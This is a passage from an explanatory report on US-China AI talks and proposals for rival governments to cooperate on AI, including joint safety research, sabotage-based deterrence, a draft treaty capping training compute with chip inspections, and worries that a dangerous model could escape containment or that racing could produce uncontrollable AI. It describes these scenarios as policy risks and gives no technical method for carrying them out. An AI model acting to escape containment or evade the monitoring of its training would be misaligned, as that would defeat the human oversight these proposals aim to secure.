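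Bessent also claimed that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that an American lead was therefore the best defence. But the agents in the year's best-known attack ran on OpenAI's models, so a larger American lead would not have prevented it.

American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil its models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter chip controls, so it had an interest in publicising the case, but the accusation may still be true. Asia Times reported that intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier AI were set to top the agenda of the September summit. Cooperation on safety may require laboratories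 to reveal how they test and secure their models, but an American company that thinks it is a victim of theft will want to reveal less.

Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he ruled out regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Some members of Congress disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

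Beijing speaks more readily about common rules, but its plans favour faster adoption. In August 2025 it set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 90 per cent of their potential users by 2030. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI just before the Shenzhen meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected that countries should not form "closed and exclusive" circles, Yicai reported. China is meanwhile building up its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

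### A cheap substitute or a first step?

| Promise | Result by early December 2026 | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023: study the risks together | More summits, no binding limits | Almost none |
| Geneva, 2024: exchange views | No second round under Biden | Officials' time |
| November 2024: human control of nuclear use | No published means of checking | None for Washington, slight for Beijing |
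| Beijing, May 2026: new talks on AI | One session, in September | Officials' time |
| Washington, September 2026: regular dialogue and incident channel | November session unconfirmed, channel not known to be working | Little until someone has to send an alert |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: human involvement in military AI, by Bessent's account | Nothing in writing | None until someone defines it |

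On a sceptical reading of this record, the two governments are willing to cooperate only when they have to give up almost nothing. They have promised to talk and to keep control of weapons they already wanted to control. Neither has delayed a model or opened a laboratory to the other, and both still compete as hard as before. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suspected that the modest results of the September summit were close to the most the present relationship would allow. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

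One hopeful view is that governments that distrust each other usually start with steps like these, whose failure would do little harm, then use what they learn to attempt something harder. The Cold War hotline, for example, came before the agreements that limited missiles. Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". McGuire, despite his doubts, also thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the danger and build some confidence.

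So far, the sceptical reading fits the record better. Geneva was also supposed to be a first step, and more than two years passed before the next official session. People remember the hotline partly because larger agreements followed it, and they tend to forget early talks that led nowhere. But three years of steps that required little sacrifice do not show that more demanding ones will never come, because a cautious government that was willing to cooperate would probably have started with the same steps. A treaty by now was too much to expect, and Chan considers "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

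The talks also made some progress in 2026. They now have senior leaders, and the proposed channel would require each government to admit failures it might prefer to hide. A first alert from one government about an accident the other had not yet noticed would be better evidence of willingness to cooperate than all the statements since Bletchley. It would be hard for outsiders to observe, though, since both governments might keep it secret.

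An easier test is whether the talks survive an unrelated dispute. China broke off several military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue depends on the trade talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If they fail to extend the truce but their officials still discuss AI accidents, it will be easier to believe that both governments value the talks for their own sake.

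## Proposals for AI agreements between rivals

Researchers and strategists have proposed much more than the United States and China have agreed to in their official talks. These proposals are arguments about what rivals could or should do, so they are not evidence of what either government will do. They differ most in how much a government would have to give up, or reveal to its rival.

### Joint safety research

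Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology for selfish reasons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, and American officials could explain the early devices without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves.

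Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for AI research that rivals could share on similar terms. They considered four areas:

- Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model.
- Protocols: shared written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident.
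- Infrastructure: shared computers and software for safety research.
- Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

They then judged how far cooperation in each area might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
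|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research is a little riskier, because a partner could hide a flaw in the shared tools and use it to fake compliance later. Developers could reduce that danger by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. Evaluations are harder to share because a technique that draws out a model's best performance in a test may also make the model more useful. Researchers found, for example,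 that telling models to think step by step greatly improved their answers on many tasks.

By this measure, Washington and Beijing have not simply started with the easiest subjects. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November 2026 is cooperation on evaluations. The incident channel requires a shared definition of an incident, which falls under protocols.

The ratings are informed guesses, and none of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution. Chinese officials might think that research on inspecting data centres would expose far more than the ratings in the table reflect. Bucknall and colleagues also did not estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The safest areas require so little sacrifice that a government could take part in them even if it would never accept limits on its own models.

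Still, joint research on verification would be useful whatever the motives behind it. A later agreement would need tools that both sides trust, and each side will more readily trust a tool its own engineers helped build. American and Chinese scientists are already used to working together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

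### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Scholars from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have proposed that the United States and China coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. This would require somewhat more of the two governments than joint research does, because police and regulators would have to act on what the other side tells them. But it largely avoids the problem of relative gains, since neither country gains on the other when a gang loses its ability to attack hospitals. The two governments agreed in 2024 to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, for similar reasons.

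State capacity is a more useful guide for agreements to stop terrorists from making a pathogen than for any other proposal. Each government already wants to stop them, so the main doubt is whether it can find them. As with polio, the weakest country may determine everyone's safety, so capable states have a reason to help others police their laboratories and companies.

Chinese and American interests still diverge in places. Some governments tolerate or employ criminal hackers, and Washington may consider someone Beijing calls a terrorist to be a political exile. The most effective measure, a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, might also require China to give up the most.

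### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that does not rely on either side's willingness to cooperate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI that could give the rival lasting dominance. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and perhaps bomb data centres if those failed. Each side, expecting this, would hold back from an all-out attempt. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

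Deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty or trust, and both countries already have spies and hackers. It might also lead to cooperation, since a government that fears sabotage has a reason to prove that its data centres are being used for ordinary work.

But the threat of sabotage may not be believable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 100 units if a rival's project succeeded and 100 units in a war. Sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. The expected loss from sabotage is 5 units, so it is worthwhile only if the government thinks the project has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that officials with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Such officials would put the chance far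 below 10 per cent, and they seem very unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed country over what looks like a commercial software project.

They might change their minds if a rival's AI visibly began to improve itself, but by then sabotage could be too late. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way governments used satellites to count missile launchers, so a government might attack a project that posed no threat or overlook one that did. It is unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop a determined state. A bombing campaign could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Most of the world's advanced chips also come from Taiwan, where the two countries might fight anyway.

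Deterrence also requires cooperation. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. That makes sense only if each side is willing to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability through a negotiated agreement, the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences.

Even if deterrence worked perfectly, it would only stop a country from trying to dominate the others. Commercial competition could still produce an AI system that nobody can control.

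### A treaty against superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence because it fears human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would last until researchers knew how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

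The United States and China would govern the treaty as the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the system from day to day, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the treaty and might later be able to join the council.

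The main limits apply to training, the process that gives a model its abilities. The draft measures a training run by the number of calculations it uses.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance disclosure of code and data, approved techniques only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
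| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Companies could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ calculations to train them further. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the ban's threshold, and by late 2025 it was no longer among the largest models.

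To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. The draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, or their equivalent without monitoring, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger groups of chips would have to go into monitored data centres. At half its rated speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. A thousand hidden H100s would take a little over three weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to find nearly all the chips, because if they found 99 per cent of several million, tens of thousands would still be missing.

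Verification would work in three steps:

1. Find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, satellite images, informants and inspections at short notice.
2. Track new chips from the few factories that can make them.
3. Check what the chips are doing. Inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would check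 for it by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and spying. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The research ban is the weakest part of the plan. The rules on chips resemble the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could check compliance on site. The research ban is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. If secret research continued, the council would have to keep lowering the limits, and a country that wanted the treaty to fail could veto each reduction.

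### Which steps need capacity and which need consent?

| Step | What a capable state could do by itself | What needs a rival's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban large training runs | Order its own companies to stop | A matching ban |
| Find existing chips | Search company, customs and electricity records | Inspections that confirm the count, including at military sites |
| Monitor chip use | Install equipment and train staff | Foreign inspectors with the power to refuse a training run |
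| Restrict research | License or question its own scientists | Some way to check secret government programmes |
| Restrain other countries | Control exports and impose sanctions | Agreement on whom to punish and when to use force |

China's record of registering algorithms and testing chatbots suggests it could do most of what the middle column requires. The United States probably could too, although Congress and the courts might resist limits on research. A government could take all these steps while refusing everything in the last column, but its rival would then have to trust that government's claim that it had complied.

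Even state capacity is less certain than it looks. The plan relies heavily on whistleblowers to detect secret research, but China punished doctors in Wuhan who spoke up about COVID-19. A state that is very good at making companies obey can still be bad at finding out what they are hiding.

The treaty would also require a different sacrifice from each country. The United States would give up most of its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and China would give up an industry it wants to expand. Both countries would have the same limit on new models, which could be easier for China to accept than a freeze on unequal numbers of nuclear warheads. But the United States would still have more chips and better existing models, so China might not regard the terms as equal.

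Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist. They propose building up to one in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They expect leaders to become willing once they understand the danger. Perhaps they would, but officials who agreed on a 10 per cent chance of extinction might still disagree about whether a rival would keep its promise, or whether their own country could manage the risk better.

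### Could governments become willing too late?

So far the worry has been that states able to restrain AI will not want to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries instead that governments might decide to restrain AI after an accident or a frightening discovery, and then find that they no longer can.

His reasoning depends on the fact that training a model takes far more chips than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a handful can run it afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, a government that wants to contain it must therefore watch very small groups of chips as well as large data centres. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy survives. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

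Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates four as reversible, three of them largely political: states refusing international verification, failing to enforce the rules, and giving way to pressure from AI companies. If he is right, governments could recover their willingness to cooperate but not necessarily their capacity.

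That is a serious objection to waiting for a disaster to change leaders' minds. It also complicates the hopeful view of the US-China talks, since ten years of small steps might build enough trust for a treaty only after it could no longer work. But nobody can say when that point will come. Barnett works for the same organisation as the people who wrote the draft treaty, and he mostly asks whether a plan like theirs would remain possible. He notes that governments content with weaker assurances, such as making companies liable for harm, would have less need for such close monitoring.

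Barnett recommends measures that require little sacrifice today. Governments could require new chips to report their location, and could encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. The United States and China could tell each other where their main AI data centres are. A government can take most of these steps without deciding whether it will ever want a treaty.

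One of Barnett's recommendations is harder to reconcile with cooperation. He wants to keep chip production limited to a few companies and to sell chip-making equipment only to countries likely to accept verification later. Washington would have to judge now whether China would do so. If Washington refuses to sell, China has more reason to build its own chip industry, which would make the supply chain harder to monitor.

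### Keep a lead, or stop racing?

Advocates of caution disagree about whether the United States should try to stay ahead of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that it should, partly for safety reasons. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use some of its advantage to make AI safe. With that lead, Washington could set up an international safety regime and press China to join.

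Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related proposal that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by denying chips to their adversaries, and then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported them. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

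In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If so, the United States could have spent a few months, but not years, on extra safety work without losing its lead. A longer pause would have needed China's agreement, however strong the American position was at the start.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions other parts of Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan would require China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also assumes that an American government would use its lead to make AI safer, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. An American monopoly on superintelligence might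 also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei in 2024 that nobody can win a race to build something nobody knows how to control. He suggested that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies for their own protection, then press other countries to do the same. This requires less of Beijing than a treaty, because the Communist Party presumably does not want to lose power to an AI. But domestic standards alone would not reassure a rival that suspected a secret military project.

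Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying behind this story comes from technology companies, which gain from looser regulation if officials believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the US decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. It warns that China might start racing if Americans keep behaving as though it already has.

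Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that American claims of a race go beyond the evidence. Beijing's published plans emphasize spreading AI through the economy more than building superintelligence. But some Chinese companies want to build it. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence. China also has fewer advanced chips, so its behaviour so far may reflect limited capacity as much as its intentions.

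The two sides make different assumptions about China's willingness to accept limits. Those who want the United States to build a lead before seeking an agreement assume that China will not accept serious limits while it has a good chance of catching up, but will if it falls far enough behind. They would be wrong if China agreed to burdensome, verifiable limits while close to the frontier, or if a growing American lead only made China more determined to catch up and less willing to talk. China's efforts to make its own chips are some evidence for the second possibility, though the United States has relaxed its chip export controls too often for a clean test.

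People who see the race itself as the danger assume that China would hold back if the United States did, if only out of self-interest. Evidence of a large secret Chinese superintelligence project would count heavily against that assumption, and so would a Chinese refusal to match American restraint that China could verify.

The United States could test both views without giving up its lead. It might offer to pause its largest training runs for two months, let Chinese inspectors verify the pause, and extend it only if China paused its own under American inspection. If China accepted, those who want to lead first would have to explain why it agreed when it was not far behind. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since Beijing might fear a trick or object to inspectors on principle. The offer would also show how much of its lead Washington was willing to risk.
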